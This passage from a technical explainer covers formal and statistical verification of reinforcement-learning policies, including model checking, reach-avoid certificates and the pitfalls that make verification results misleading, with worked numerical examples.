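| Statistical | Many independent runs | An interval with a confidence level, for the tested starting states | Rare failures |
| Exact | Every transition probability | The satisfaction probability in the model | The number of reachable states |
| Certificate | The equations of motion and the distribution of disturbances | A proven lower bound for every state in a starting region | Certificates are hard to find, and the bound may be loose |

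An exact check of a neural-network policy runs the network once in each state the policy can reach. This fixes the action in each of those states, which reduces the MDP to a Markov chain, where no choices remain. A model checker can then compute the chain's probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) points out that the number of layers and neurons is therefore not an obstacle.

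*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) used the model checker Storm to check small networks whose weights a language model had written directly, without training. All 18 networks, across three environments, reached the highest achievable probability of meeting their requirements. In another test, with a fuel-reserve requirement, a round of edits raised the share of states where one network chose an optimal action to 98.4%, but the network then violated the requirement. A few wrong actions can make a policy fail if they occur in states that most runs pass through. These requirements had no deadline. To check one with a deadline, the designer adds a step limit to the formula and, if the policy takes the step count as input, includes that count in the model's state.

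If the model is learned from data, its errors affect even an exact calculation of the satisfaction probability. Suppose that in every state, the learned and true probabilities of any set of next states differ by at most η. Over H steps, the calculated and true satisfaction probabilities can then differ by up to Hη, which is 0.2 for H = 200 and η = 0.001.

The same factor of H appears when a simpler policy is verified in place of the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) verifies a decision tree that imitates the network. If the two disagree on a share ε of decisions, the network's probability of reaching a bad state is at most Hε above the tree's. With H = 200 and ε = 0.01, Hε is 2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The paper therefore also tests the network statistically, in 10,000 episodes.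 The agents collided in 0.2% of episodes and reached all their targets in 48.2%, compared with 0.3% and 43.8% for the tree.

A certificate is a function used to prove a lower bound on the probability of success without listing the states. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) defines one for a fixed horizon. The function R(x, i) assigns a number to each state x with i steps left. Ignoring some slack terms, R must be at most 1 in the target, at most 0 in bad states, and at most 0 elsewhere when no steps are left. In all other cases, it must be at most its expected value after the next step. R then never exceeds the true success probability, so its lowest value over the starting region is a lower bound on that probability for every start in the region.

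For the robot that always walks, docking with probability 0.3 per step and otherwise staying put, R = 1 − 0.7^i meets these conditions exactly and gives a guarantee of 0.657 for three steps. An exact fit is rarely possible in continuous environments, so Mazouz and colleagues use a program to search for polynomials and subtract the slack from the guarantee. A slack of 0.001 at each of 200 steps lowers the guarantee by 0.2. They prove that their bounds are tighter than those of an earlier finite-horizon certificate, and their case studies cover several linear and nonlinear systems.

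This search suits polynomial controllers. For neural policies, *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the usual method, which trains a second network as the certificate. A verifier looks for states where the certificate's conditions fail, adds them to the training data, and repeats until none remain. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains the controller and the certificate together. Its certificates prove a reach-avoid probability of at least 1 − 1/β, which is 0.99 for β = 100. Mazouz and colleagues caution that such networks can be verified only if their architectures are simple.

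### How a check can mislead

Choosing the best of many policies by their test results, then reporting its result from the same runs, tends to overstate how often it satisfies the specification. If 20 policies each have a satisfaction probability of 0.9 and each gets 100 test runs, the best one will satisfy the specification in about 95 runs on average. In 38% of such comparisons, its 95% confidence interval will lie entirely above 0.9. Testing the chosen policy again on fresh runs removes this bias.

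An interval computed from simulated runs applies only to the simulator. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, a million simulated runs give a precise but wrong estimate of how often the real robot meets the specification. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) makes the related point that conclusions from simulation depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent real ones. Some runs on the physical robot are therefore necessary, even if there are too few to prove a strict limit.

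The labelling function can miss violations or report false ones. If a camera misses one stairwell entry in five, a policy that enters a stairwell in 1% of runs appears to do so in 0.8%. If the camera mistakenly reports a stairwell in one of every 10,000 states, about 5% of safe 500-step runs count as violations. Someone should check the labels against a random sample of runs, including runs marked as successes.

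Runs that share a floor, an operator or a battery charge may succeed or fail together. If a tester makes 20 runs on each of 50 mornings, and outcomes within a morning have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 208 independent runs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated robot does one job after another without resets, recommends counting whole runs instead of jobs, because each job depends on the state left by the previous one. For a claim about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* counts objects instead of trials.

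An average over starting states can hide bad ones. If a robot can start from any of 100 squares, an average satisfaction probability of 0.95 may mean that it succeeds 95% of the time from every square, or that it always succeeds from 95 squares and never from the other five. Certificates avoid this problem because they cover the worst starting state. Showing by testing that the failure probability is below 0.1% from every square, with 95% confidence that all 100 claims hold, takes about 7,600 failure-free runs per square, or 760,000 in total.

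### Distance from the best policy

A high satisfaction probability doesn't show that a policy is close to optimal. If a policy's measured probability is 0.93, the best policy might achieve 0.94 or 0.9999. A near-optimal policy can also have a very low satisfaction probability, as in the jammed doors example. Test runs of a policy can give a lower bound on the best achievable probability, but not an upper bound.

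An upper limit on how well any policy can do has to come from something other than evaluating the trained policy. Gross compares each network with the maximum that Storm computes over all policies. With a deadline, the designer should compute that maximum for the same H and include policies whose actions depend on the time step. When the transition probabilities are unknown, a PAC guarantee can bound the gap between the trained policy and the best one, if the learning algorithm has such a guarantee and training ran long enough for it to apply. Otherwise, the designer can train several other policies and check whether any does better, but if none does, they may all share the same weakness.
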